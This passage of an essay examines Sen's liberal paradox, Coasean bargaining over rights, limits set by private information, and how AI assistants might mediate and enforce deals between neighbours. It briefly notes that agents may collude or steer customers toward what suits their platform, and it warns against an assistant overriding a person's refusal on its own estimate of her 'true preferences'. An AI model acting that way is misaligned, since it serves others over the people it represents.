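Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who think that social judgements should depend only on how well off each person is, objected that such a rule lets trivial differences decide whose preferences count. Alice's nosy preferences count if a change leaves Bob a penny better off, but not if it leaves him a penny worse off. Chang replied that Bob would bear a loss to satisfy someone else's nosiness only in the second case.

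Applying the proposal to the houses one pair at a time creates a larger difficulty. Wherever the neighbours disagree, only personal preferences count, so Bob's taste for green and Alice's taste for blue decide the same two comparisons that their rights decided before. Together with their shared preference for red and yellow over blue and green, this brings back Sen's circle. Chang constructs measures of social welfare that rank all outcomes without circles, but they violate conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose. A mediator's task is easier because it only has to compare the deal with the fallback. In that comparison, Chang's proposal lets the nosy preferences count, provided that both parties really want the deal.

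### Saari and Petron on the costs people impose

In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron shift attention from the people who hold rights to the people harmed when those rights are used. They measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another by counting the outcomes that person ranks between them. Bob's right puts blue and green above blue and yellow. Alice has the opposite preference and ranks red and yellow between those two outcomes, so Bob's choice of green imposes what they call a strong negative externality on her. Her choice of blue does the same to him.

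This happens whenever two people are in a three-step circle like the neighbours'. Alice agrees with two of the steps, her own right and the unanimous preference. Together these steps fix her ranking of the three outcomes, with blue and yellow first and blue and green last. Bob's right then puts her last choice above her first. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Saari and Petron conclude that Sen's circles describe a dysfunctional society in which everyone suffers badly from what others do. They propose letting right-holders decide only when their choice imposes no strong negative externality on anyone.

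They state these results for any number of people, which is too general. Suppose three people rank three outcomes from best to worst. The first ranks them A, C, B; the second B, A, C; and the third C, B, A. If the first has the right to decide between A and B, the second between B and C, and the third between C and A, their choices put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Yet whenever a choice goes against another person's ranking, the two outcomes are adjacent in that ranking, so no externality is strong.

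The remedy also has a drawback in the case of the two neighbours, since it suspends Alice's right to blue and Bob's right to green because each minds so much about the other's house. This is a milder form of the position Sen called an "empty box", because rights would still hold against weak objections, but anyone hostile enough could defeat them. The measure of strength is also crude because it depends on how many options are on the list. If there were only two, no objection could count as strong, however bitter. Saari and Petron mention using numerical intensities instead, which would fix this problem but still let hostile people defeat other people's rights.

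### Three hard cases

Suppose first that a neighbour hates orange, and the house opposite is orange. She may dislike seeing it from her kitchen, or she may dislike the owner and want to deny him a colour he loves. Chang would treat these motives differently. He counts a wish not to encounter pornography as a reason to restrict its public display, so long as the wish concerns one's own experience and not how other people should live. By the same reasoning, her dislike of the view counts even if the owner objects, while her grudge counts only if he too would gain from a change. Sen would let the owner choose the colour in either case. Saari and Petron usually would too, but with an exception for strong negative effects, such as those of wearing a shirt whose colour signals support for a rival gang, which in some cities can provoke a lethal reaction. A trade is easy to imagine in the case of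 the house, because the neighbour might gladly pay for a different paint.

A parent who objects to an adult child's religion may suffer far more than anyone does from orange paint. Saari and Petron's remedy could therefore take the decision away from the child, which is hard to accept. Chang's proposal protects the child from the parent's objection, but would count that objection in favour of a deal they both wanted, such as the child attending the parent's services in return for help with the rent. Sen's point about contracts is most persuasive here. A contract can at best get the child to attend services, but the parent wants the child to believe. The parent may also long for the child to return to the family's faith and still be appalled at the idea of paying for it.

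The flatmate kept awake by music wants to rest in her own bed, which is a personal preference rather than a nosy one. The other flatmate's preference is personal too, so Dworkin's distinction excludes neither, and the question is where one person's right to play music ends. Saari and Petron's approach works better here than it did with religion. They compare it to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when someone complains, so the trouble of complaining filters out weak objections. The flatmate may well want quiet after eleven and still refuse to do extra cleaning in exchange, because she thinks she is already entitled to it. Her refusal also shows that wanting an outcome is different from wanting to make a concession for it, though her reason has nothing to do with minding her own business.

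### What an assistant can infer

An assistant that works for both Alice and Bob may try to infer their rankings from their past choices. Suppose Alice has repainted her house four times and chosen blue each time. She would do this if she had the ranking that creates the paradox, since blue is better for her whatever Bob chooses. But she would also do it if she cared more about her own house than about his, and then the trade would leave her worse off. The assistant therefore can't tell from her choices whether she could gain from the trade.

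An assistant can learn more from Alice's messages, but mostly about her desires. If she writes that she would live in a red house just to see Bob's painted yellow, she may mean it, or she may only be venting after an argument. Even if she means it, she may not want to propose it to him. The AI mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment could see each side's priorities, but an assistant reading Alice's messages has to guess at hers. Asking her directly may not give an accurate answer either, since she might misreport her preferences to get better terms, but it lets her turn the idea down.

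If the assistant discounted Alice's refusal as the product of anger or a misunderstanding, it would be acting on its own estimate of her true preferences. The economist John Harsanyi defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a calm state of mind. He distinguished them from manifest preferences, which show in people's behaviour. Chang points out that a Pareto principle based on true preferences could justify imposing a trade on people who refuse it, or forbidding one that they both want. An assistant that acted on its estimate would take on the same power, with the added risk that the estimate was wrong.

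An inferred ranking is therefore a reason to ask about a deal, not an offer or an acceptance. The assistant should describe the exchange when it asks Alice: "Would you agree to paint your house red if Bob agreed to paint his yellow?" If it asks only whether she prefers red and yellow to blue and green, it won't learn whether she wants to make that bargain with him. If she answers that the color of Bob's house is up to him, the assistant has no mistake to correct, and the houses stay blue and green.

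## Bargaining over rights when bargaining is cheap

Suppose Alice and Bob both tell the assistant that they would take the deal. They still have to settle its terms. The argument's third premise is that people in their position can settle them without spending more on bargaining than the deal is worth. Economists' confidence in this goes back to Ronald Coase's article on smoke, noise and stray cattle.

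### The doctor and the confectioner

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) discussed an 1879 London lawsuit. A confectioner had used one of his noisy mortars in the same spot for more than sixty years when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen. The noise made it hard for the doctor to listen to his patients' chests, so he sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

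The judges thought they were deciding how people would use the land. Coase replied that the doctor could still waive his new right for a price. He gave no figures for this case, so suppose the machinery adds £300 a year to the confectioner's income and the noise takes £200 a year from the doctor's. The doctor will accept anything over £200 to put up with the noise, and the confectioner will pay up to £300, so they can agree on, say, £250, and the machinery runs. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would have had to offer more than £300 for quiet worth only £200 to him, so the machinery would still have run. If the noise costs the doctor £400 a year instead, the machinery stops no matter who wins.

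| | Doctor has a right to quiet | Confectioner has a right to make noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise costs the doctor £200 | Machinery runs, and the confectioner pays £200 to £300 | Machinery runs, and nobody pays |
| Noise costs the doctor £400 | Machinery stops, and nobody pays | Machinery stops, and the doctor pays £300 to £400 |

The court's decision therefore changes who pays but not whether the machinery runs. The same holds if the parties have a cheaper solution, such as a £100 wall that would deaden the noise. Someone builds the wall in all of these cases. The confectioner pays for it if the doctor has the right to quiet, and otherwise the doctor pays.

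The reasoning depends on treating money that someone turns down as a cost. In Coase's main example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3.

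### What Coase's result takes for granted

The economist George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. A small version of it holds for the two neighbours. If they can trade, they end up with red and yellow houses whichever rights they start with. They need to trade if each controls the colour of their own house, but not if each controls the other's colour, as Harel and Nitzan proposed.

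The theorem requires that everyone know who holds the right. Alice and Bob meet this condition, but the flatmates who disagree about late-night music may not. If one thinks she is entitled to play it and the other thinks she is entitled to sleep, each expects the other to pay, and neither will. A mediator can't resolve this by bargaining, because the flatmates have to know who is selling the right before they can discuss a price.

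Coase also assumed that bargaining costs nothing, which he called "very unrealistic". When transaction costs exceed the gain from a deal, the right stays where the court put it, so the court's decision determines how people use the land.

What people will pay for a right depends on how much money they have. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even though the sale is inefficient. A flatmate with little money might refuse £200 for her right to quiet but be unable to pay £200 for it if she lacked it. Whether the flat is quiet then depends on who held the right at the start. This matters little for small sums, but it can matter a great deal when a right is most of what a person has to sell.

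Coase also measured efficiency by the value of production, which makes sense for cakes and medical appointments but not for Alice's dislike of a red house, which has no market price. Trading one colour for another avoids this problem, since each neighbour only has to say whether they prefer the trade to what they have. The problem returns when one of them wants something extra before agreeing.

### The limit set by private information

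Suppose the flatmates' lease allows music after eleven, and the music lover could sell that right to her flatmate, who wants quiet. Each knows how much the right is worth to her, but knows only that its worth to the other is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100. A deal is worthwhile whenever quiet is worth more to the buyer than music is to the seller, which happens half the time. If they made every worthwhile deal and no others, their average combined gain would be a sixth of £100, or about £17.

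They won't manage it, because each does better by misrepresenting her figure. The music lover exaggerates what silence would cost her, and the other flatmate plays down how badly she sleeps. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can fully solve this problem if it has to meet three conditions:

- Neither party expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out.
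- No money comes from outside.
- The trade happens whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never otherwise.

The proof assumes that the two figures are independent and that their possible ranges overlap and have no gaps. It covers every possible form of bargaining because of a result called the revelation principle. For any negotiation between the flatmates, a mediator could instead ask each of them privately for her figure and then negotiate for her as she would have done. Neither would have a reason to lie, since the mediator would already be using the strategy she would have chosen for herself. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which each person reports a number and does best by being honest.

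A mediator has to spend money to make honesty each person's best strategy. To stop the music lover from exaggerating, it could pay her what quiet is worth to her flatmate, an amount that her own report does not affect. To stop the flatmate from understating, it could charge the flatmate what playing music is worth to the music lover. If quiet is worth 0.7 to the flatmate and music is worth 0.3 to the music lover, the mediator pays out 0.7 and collects 0.3, so it loses 0.4, which is the entire gain from the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that in this example any procedure that completes every worthwhile deal needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, so the subsidies would total at least as much as the deals are worth.

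Without a subsidy, the best the flatmates can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. They can achieve this with a simple game in which each writes down a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of her value plus 1/12. If silence costs the music lover 0.5 and is worth 0.6 to her flatmate, she asks for about 0.58 and her flatmate offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

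The flatmates miss 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but still get about 84 percent of the possible gain, because the deals they miss are the ones with the least to gain. When value and cost are both uniform between 0 and 1, a gap of size g between them has density 1 − g, so the average gain is the integral of g(1 − g) over the gaps at which the flatmates trade. This is 1/6 if they trade whenever value exceeds cost, and 9/64 if they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4.

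| Procedure | When the flatmates trade | Average total gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's figure | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary procedure without a subsidy | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2, take it or leave it | Value is above 1/2 and cost is below it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

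### What a mediator can do about it

In this example, a mediator that relies only on what the parties choose to tell it can achieve at most 84 percent of the full gain, however intelligent it is. It can still do much better than an angry conversation between the parties. Even a fixed price achieves three-quarters of the full gain and gives nobody a reason to bluff.

How the mediator earns its money greatly affects how much the flatmates gain. The broker in the last row buys from one flatmate and sells to the other, and it makes the most profit by blocking many deals that would have benefited both. It keeps half the gains from the remaining deals, so the flatmates together get 1/24, about 30 percent of what the best procedure would give them.

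A mediator could do better if it had other information about the parties. Suppose it knows from their messages that one flatmate would pay at least 0.6 for quiet and that the other would keep quiet for 0.4 or less. It can then propose a price of 0.5, and both will accept. But the flatmates would soon learn that what they tell their assistant affects the price. They would become more careful, and the information would be private again.

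Some rights trades avoid most of the problem. If the assistant asks Alice and Bob separately whether they would exchange red for yellow, with no payment and no second offer, each does best to answer honestly. If Alice says no to a deal she wants, she loses it, and if she says yes to one she doesn't want, she may be committed to it. The exchange goes ahead exactly when both prefer it. This procedure misses trades in which Alice would gain a lot and Bob would lose a little, even though a payment from her would make both better off. But allowing payments also makes bluffing possible. The assistant also has to mean it when it says there will be no second offer, or Bob may refuse in the hope of a better one.

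Forty years later, economists still regard this as a basic limit. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, starts by observing that asymmetric information seriously hinders mutually beneficial agreements, and mentions labour contracts and international agreements as examples of negotiations that cover several matters at once.

### Do people bargain over their entitlements?

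In 1982, the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the legal scholar Matthew Spitzer published laboratory tests of Coase's prediction. A coin toss made one of two students the "controller", who could choose alone from a list of outcomes, each of which set a payment for both students. The other student could offer to share the money in return for a different choice. In one version, the controller could take $12 and leave the other with nothing, while the best outcome for the pair paid $14 in total. The pairs generally chose the $14 outcome, as Coase would predict, but they typically split the money evenly. The controller then went home with $7, which was $5 less than they could have taken without bargaining.

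These results support the efficiency half of the theorem in almost ideal conditions, with clear rights, two parties and known payoffs. They count against the idea that the holder of a right will insist on being paid for it. The students may have felt that a coin toss gave nobody a real claim. In a follow-up by Hoffman and Spitzer, controllers who won the role in a game and were told they had earned it kept more. People who think of a right as truly theirs, as Alice does of her walls, may bargain harder than the students in the first experiment did.

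Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, found a different obstacle when they ran markets among 44 students at Cornell University. In the first three markets, half the students owned tokens that the experimenters would exchange for cash, at a value that differed by student. Theory predicted that half the tokens would change hands, or 33 over the three rounds, and exactly 33 did. The experimenters then gave half the students a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore, and ran four more markets under the same rules. Because they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half should again have changed hands, but only a fifth of the predicted sales took place. In similar markets for pens, the figure was 41 percent. The median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay, and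 repeating the markets did not increase sales.

This is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. Difficulty in trading did not cause it, since the same students traded tokens freely under the same rules. A mediator that made trading easier would therefore not have increased mug sales. The gap between selling and buying prices can be far wider for more serious matters. In an earlier survey by Thaler, people demanded ten to a hundred times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove the same risk.

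This means that the starting point of a rights trade matters even when bargaining is free. Alice and Bob would each give up something they have to gain something they don't, so both may turn down an exchange they would have chosen if they had started with neither colour. Krier leaves open whether AI agents should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully. Correcting it looks risky when a right is at stake. Someone who refuses to sell her privacy for twice what she would pay to buy it may be making a mistake, but she may also think that losing a protection is worse than never having had it.

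Field evidence supports the theorem less than Hoffman and Spitzer's laboratory experiments do. In a 1999 study, the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth interviewed lawyers from twenty American nuisance cases, which are lawsuits over things like noise and smells. In each case, a court had granted or refused an order to stop the activity. None of the parties bargained after the judgment, and the lawyers did not think the parties would have bargained if the other side had won. The lawyers blamed bad feeling between the parties and a distaste for exchanging such rights for cash.

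Farnsworth's twenty cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Neighbours who can strike a deal usually do so before a judge rules, so cases that reach judgment involve unusually stubborn people. In some cases the winner may also have valued the right more than the loser did, and then Coase would not expect a trade. But neighbours who can't stand each other are the kind of people who might need a mediator, and Alice and Bob are more like Farnsworth's litigants than like students who have just met.

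Neighbours who get on may not bargain either. Robert Ellickson, another legal scholar, went to Shasta County, California, in 1982 to see how real ranchers and their neighbours dealt with stray cattle. He found that they relied on informal norms of neighbourliness, largely regardless of who was legally liable. Many firmly believed that owners should look after their animals, and offering cash for the right to let cattle stray would have been out of place.

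### The claim that AI agents will make such bargains common

Several economists and technologists now think that AI will remove most transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the economics of AI, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. An agent does not get tired or impatient, and it can run many negotiations at once. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, says AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

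Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity, applies the idea to disputes between neighbours. Everyone would have an agent that represented their preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A delivery truck's agent would face a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach a hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price to zero. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions, which would give people with little money bargaining power they now lack.

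The case for AI mediators is strong when bargains fail only because nobody has time to make them, but much of the evidence above concerns other causes. Making negotiation easier does not reveal private information, and the students who kept their mugs could have traded them with almost no effort or expense. An agent might help with hostility, since Alice and Bob would not have to talk to each other. It could also let people ask about something without revealing their interest in it. Shahidi and colleagues describe job seekers who avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what an employer will conclude. If both sides' agents had promised in advance to ask every lawful question, asking would reveal nothing. A mediator could similarly protect Alice by disclosing her interest in a trade to Bob only if he had shown the same interest.

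Krier's answer to private information is less convincing. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each homeowner would privately enter the lowest payment he would accept, and software would combine these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same clearing price for everyone. Krier argues that homeowners would then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and would not raise their own payment. But if everyone has to agree to a common price, it must satisfy the most demanding homeowner. His number sets the price, so he can gain by exaggerating.

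For people who hold out anyway, Krier suggests a regular tax on the price they claim, and a rule that those who block a project must compensate the people who lose out as a result. These measures might well work by making refusal expensive, but a homeowner might then accept a deal that leaves him worse off than if the developer had never come. Myerson and Satterthwaite's first condition rules out such deals when staying out costs nothing. A homeowner who has to pay to refuse has a weaker right than one who can refuse for free, so the proposal gets more trades by weakening the rights that people were supposed to be trading.

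Krier also concedes that someone must decide who holds each right to begin with, which he leaves to existing law and democratic politics. He thinks a state must enforce the contracts, and that constant renegotiation of property rights would destroy people's incentive to invest. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents may misunderstand what their owners want, that sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare, and that a platform's own agent may steer customers towards what suits the platform. They consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

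Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, expects the benefits to arrive long after the technology, as they did with electricity and the tractor, because organisations and laws have to change first. He asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract negotiated by agents, and whether that person should be liable for terms that no human could read. A mediator for two neighbours has an easier task, since an agreement to exchange colours can be written in one sentence. The more rights an agent manages, the harder it is for its owner to keep track of what she has given up.

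Two papers from 2026 have sharpened the criticism. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, by Jurcys and Fenwick, considers copyright, which people already license, though often at a cost too high for individual creators. AI agents could negotiate permission and payment for these creators, but Jurcys and Fenwick warn that the agents could also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and want human institutions to supervise such markets. *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that automate more than is good for them as a group. Each firm's automation hurts the others through the market for their products, but each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do. Even costless negotiation does not change this, and the paper concludes that the obstacle is "incentive compatibility, not transaction costs".

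That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a cost of bargaining. Coase included the cost of checking that people keep a contract, so he would not have called the firms' bargaining costless if they could not hold each other to an agreement. The practical warning still applies to Alice and Bob, who face the same incentives as the firms. A mediator may make an agreement nearly costless to reach without giving either of them a reason to keep it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has begun to test whether AI agents cooperate better when they can write their own contracts.

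### The costs that keep people from asking

Some of the obstacles to bargaining that AI could remove may be worth keeping. A man who would pay £5 to stop his neighbour practising the piano doesn't knock on her door, because it would be awkward and hardly worth his time, so she practises without having to defend it. If asking were easy, he would ask, and so might everyone else on the street. She would still have the right to play, but she would spend more time refusing to sell it.

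Something similar has already happened in hiring. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI makes tailored applications easy to produce, employers can receive so many that they struggle to identify the right candidate. The effort of applying used to show that someone really wanted the job. Readers of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog made the same point about bargaining in general. One commented that people could already live in a world with a price on every good and bad, and that they hate it.

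But the pianist would have an agent too, and it could turn down the £5 without disturbing her. This removes most of the nuisance if the agent knows which offers she would refuse, but an agent that infers this from her past behaviour can easily get it wrong.

A person who refuses to sell a right can still be worse off because others sell theirs. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a customer an immediate discount if she lets her agent discourage her from buying sugary food. Before agents, the insurer had no practical way to ask, so it could conclude nothing from her silence. Once most customers have accepted, anyone who declines keeps her privacy but pays more each month than they do, and may look as though she has something to hide.

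However, making bargaining difficult protects people poorly because it does not stop those with the most resources. A developer can afford lawyers and a team to visit every house, while two flatmates may never get round to a simple exchange that both would like. The same difficulty keeps ten thousand residents from organising against a factory. There are better ways to protect people from constant offers than making all bargaining difficult. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to start charging for posts and other actions that AI has made too easy, and a similar charge could apply to offers for other people's rights.

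Every offer passes through an assistant that serves both sides, so if the pianist says that her practising is not for sale, the assistant can record that answer and stop bringing her offers. It should not tell the man next door what price she might have accepted, or treat a slightly higher bid as a reason to ask her again.

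## Making the agreement hold

Suppose Alice and Bob agree to the exchange, and they paint her house red and his yellow. The deal is worth 2 to each of them. If Alice then repaints her house blue, she gets 3 and Bob drops to 0. Bob could gain just as much by going back to green. The argument's fourth premise is that something stops them both from repainting.

### The arithmetic of a breach

So far we have used the numbers only to rank the neighbours' preferences. To compare a gain with a penalty we need amounts, so let each unit be worth £1,000. Suppose anyone who breaks the deal is caught with probability q and then pays a penalty of F units. If Alice expects Bob to keep the deal, her expected payoff is 3 − qF from repainting and 2 from keeping her word, so she has no reason to cheat if qF is at least 1. The condition is the same if she expects Bob to cheat, since she would then get 1 − qF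 from repainting and 0 from keeping her word.

A house's colour is easy to see, so q, the chance of detecting a breach, is close to 1 and a penalty of about £1,000 is enough. If only one breach in twenty came to light, the penalty would have to be £20,000, and a mistaken finding against someone who had kept the deal would be ruinous. If repainting costs more than £1,000 and both houses change colour on the same day, neither neighbour gains by changing back, even without a penalty.

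Acting in turn does not help, since Bob would still answer a red house with a green one. The neighbours could alternate, painting one wall at a time. But whoever is due to paint the last wall has nothing more to gain by doing it. The other neighbour, expecting this, has no reason to paint the wall before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier wall, so neither neighbour starts.

Repetition can help the deal hold. Suppose they repaint every year with no fixed end, and each counts a benefit next year as worth δ times the same benefit now, where δ is less than 1. Each keeps the deal until someone breaks it, after which both return to blue and green permanently. Keeping the deal is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 3 this year and 1 in every later year, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 2 for keeping the deal and 3 − 2δ for breaking it, so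 the deal holds if δ is at least 1/2.

That is harder to meet than it sounds, because δ also has to allow for the chance that the relationship ends. People may repaint a house only once in ten years. If a benefit loses 5 percent of its value to Alice for each year she has to wait, one that is ten years away is worth about 60 percent of one today. If there is also a one-in-five chance that one of them will have moved by then, δ falls to 0.48 and the deal fails. A known moving date would be worse, because nothing would deter a breach at the last repainting, which removes the deterrent at the one before it, and so on back to the first. If paint were cheap and Bob could retaliate within a week, Alice would gain from a breach for only a week, and she would need very little patience to keep the deal.

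### Checking that Prude reads the book

Sen returned to the contractual solution in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Prude has agreed to read the novel so that Lewd will not. Prude has good reason to pretend, so a policeman enforcing the contract would have to check that he was reading and not just turning the pages. Sen thought that such policing could "powerfully – and chillingly – endanger liberty itself".

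This objection is much stronger for books than for houses. Bob can check Alice's side of the deal by looking out of his window. What people read, believe or say to a spouse is private partly because others can't observe it, so raising q means intruding on what the right protected. If nobody intrudes, q stays low and the penalty has to be very high. Lewd could quiz Prude on the plot, but Prude could pass by reading a summary.

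Prude would give up his privacy along with his choice of reading if he also agreed to the inspection, as a defender of contracts might suggest. Both men prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, but Prude may not prefer this if he has to read it under supervision.

Sen also considered whether the two might keep the agreement voluntarily. If they always follow their desires, they will cheat. If they can resist their desires because they have signed a contract, he asked why we should assume they would have signed it in the first place. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person can keep their word without minding their own business. Alice could want Bob's house yellow out of spite and still be too proud to break a promise. But a mediator would be unwise to rely on the parties keeping their word when they are trading because they detest each other.

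### Contracts that courts should leave alone

Collecting a penalty usually requires the power of the state. In *Lewd and Prude*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Holbo (2009) thought Sen's argument was bad because a peculiar deal between free people is still consistent with liberalism. A commenter, dsquared, replied that this ignores what enforcement involves. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state orders him to compensate Prude, imprisons him if he refuses, and uses force if he resists. dsquared thought that a liberal state should refuse to enforce some voluntary contracts, such as those that pay drug addicts to be sterilised.

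Holbo answered that supporters of free contract have always accepted that the state will enforce some stupid agreements and can rule out a few kinds. Existing law already rules some out. Basu mentions "yellow-dog contracts", in which American employers made workers give up the right to join a union. Congress outlawed these contracts in 1932. In India, a worker might be willing to let a firm dismiss him without notice in return for a very high salary, but people there typically don't sign such contracts because the courts would not uphold them. When the parties can rely only on the courts to hold each other to an agreement, refusing to enforce it can work almost as well as banning it.

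A court's refusal to enforce an agreement can also reward the person who breaks it. Basu describes a Californian who borrowed $500,000 at 12 percent interest to open a restaurant and then began to default. His lawyers discovered that state law capped interest at 11 percent, and argued that the whole contract was void and that he owed no interest. Alice runs a similar risk if she paints her house red and a court then declines to hear her case against Bob. A mediator should therefore tell both neighbours whether a court would enforce the deal before either of them acts on it.

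### Damages, reputation and promises

Part of the objection disappears if the remedy is money. English and American courts usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay damages, and rarely force anyone to carry out a personal act. Bob could refuse to live in a yellow house, but he would have to compensate Alice for her loss, which is 2 if she is left with a red house beside a green one. Since he gains only 1 by cheating, he would keep the deal as long as he thought she had at least a 50% chance of winning in court. Damages don't solve the problem of evidence, though, because Lewd would still have to prove that Prude had skipped chapters. A court would also have to decide how much money Lewd's disappointment was worth, unless the two had agreed on a sum in advance.

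Reputation can hold people to an agreement without a court. In *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to make AI agents cooperate, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that reputation works if people can see enough of one another's past dealings and expect to deal again, possibly with someone else. The reason a person behaved badly may also matter, because someone who stopped cooperating with a cheat can look like a cheat. People on a street can easily keep track of who painted what. In private matters, using reputation this way does harm of its own, because Lewd can hurt Prude's reputation only by telling people what Prude had promised to read.

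Two other commenters on Holbo's post preferred an informal agreement that lasts only as long as both sides consent. This is hard to fault on liberal grounds, but there is no penalty for breaking it, so it looks too weak for hostile neighbours. Repetition can make it stronger. In the yearly version of the deal, if Alice breaks it, Bob only goes back to green, which he was always entitled to do. Either may withdraw at any repainting, but the deal still holds if both care enough about later years. A mediator could propose the exchange for one year, then ask both whether they want to renew it.

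### Mediators that make the moves

Software can also hold people to a deal by acting for them. In game theory, a mediator is a third party to whom players may hand over their moves, so it has more power than an assistant that only suggests terms. Its whole plan is public. It sees who has delegated and then moves for those people, while everyone else moves as usual. For the two houses, the plan could be:

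- If both neighbours delegate, paint Alice's house red and Bob's yellow.
- If only one delegates, paint that person's house the colour he or she likes.

| | Bob delegates | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice delegates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Alice paints blue | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Alice paints red | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Alice never does worse by delegating than by choosing a colour herself, and she does better if Bob delegates too. The same is true for Bob. Neither has to trust the other or face a penalty, because once both have delegated, the mediator chooses for both of them. If Bob refuses, both keep the choices they had before.

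Tewolde and colleagues prove that delegation to a mediator can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition, reputation, and contracts that attach payments to actions can do the same. They also tested six language models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any of these mechanisms, the models consistently made the selfish choice. Mediation and contracts were the most effective remedies. Repetition worked much less well when the models kept meeting new partners.

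### The Pareto Mediator

The mediator's plan is harder to specify when there are more players and options. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general rule.

1. Every player submits a move and says whether to delegate it.
2. The mediator works out what each delegating player would get if everyone simply made the submitted moves.
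3. Keeping the other players' moves fixed, it looks for new moves for the delegating players that leave none of them worse off than that.
4. From these it picks the moves that give the delegating players the highest total.

Let D be the set of players who delegate, s the submitted moves and s′ the moves actually played. The mediator maximises the sum of uᵢ(s′) over the players in D, subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for each of them.

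If Alice submits blue, Bob submits green and both delegate, the rule guarantees each at least 1, and the mediator switches them to red and yellow. If Bob carelessly submits yellow instead, the rule guarantees Alice 3 but Bob only 0, so he ends up with a yellow house next to a blue one. Because the submitted move is the fallback, anyone who delegates should still submit the move they would make on their own.

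McAleer and colleagues compared their rule with an older design, the Punishing Mediator. If everyone delegates, this mediator arranges the best total result. If anyone stays out, it uses those who delegated to make that person as badly off as possible. On a restaurant-booking platform, if one person refused to delegate, the mediator would send everyone else to the restaurant that person had picked, and hardly anyone would get a table.

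In simulations, simple learning programs acted as diners choosing among 300 restaurants, using predicted ratings from Yelp data. When the predictions matched the diners' tastes, the Pareto Mediator did nearly as well as a planner who assigned everyone a table. When private tastes mattered more than the predictions, it did much better than the planner, because diners could opt out. In another game, two players ate apples that stopped growing if nobody cleaned a river. The players learned to always delegate to the Pareto Mediator and never to the Punishing Mediator.

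The restaurant result is good evidence for letting people refuse, since refusal limited the harm done by a mediator that had misjudged what they wanted. But the promise that no delegating player ends up worse off depends on how well the mediator knows their preferences. The rule also lets the mediator pick moves that hurt players who stay out, and applying it requires the mediator to know what those players will do.

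### Programs that read each other's code

The neighbours might each have their own assistant instead of sharing one. In what theorists call a program game, each person submits a program that reads the other person's program before choosing a move. Alice and Bob could both submit a program that paints the agreed colour if the other program is identical, and otherwise paints the owner's favourite. If Bob secretly edits his copy so that it always paints green, the two programs no longer match, so Alice's paints blue and Bob gets 1 instead of 2.

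The arrangement fails if the two sides have different deals in mind. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant holds out for its own principal's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0.

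A safe Pareto improvement is a change to both programs that leaves each person at least as well off as the original programs would have, whatever those were. DiGiovanni and colleagues build one by adding a renegotiation step. Each program checks whether the other is willing to renegotiate and works out what would happen without renegotiation. If both propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. In the meeting example, both could propose the third slot whenever they would otherwise clash.

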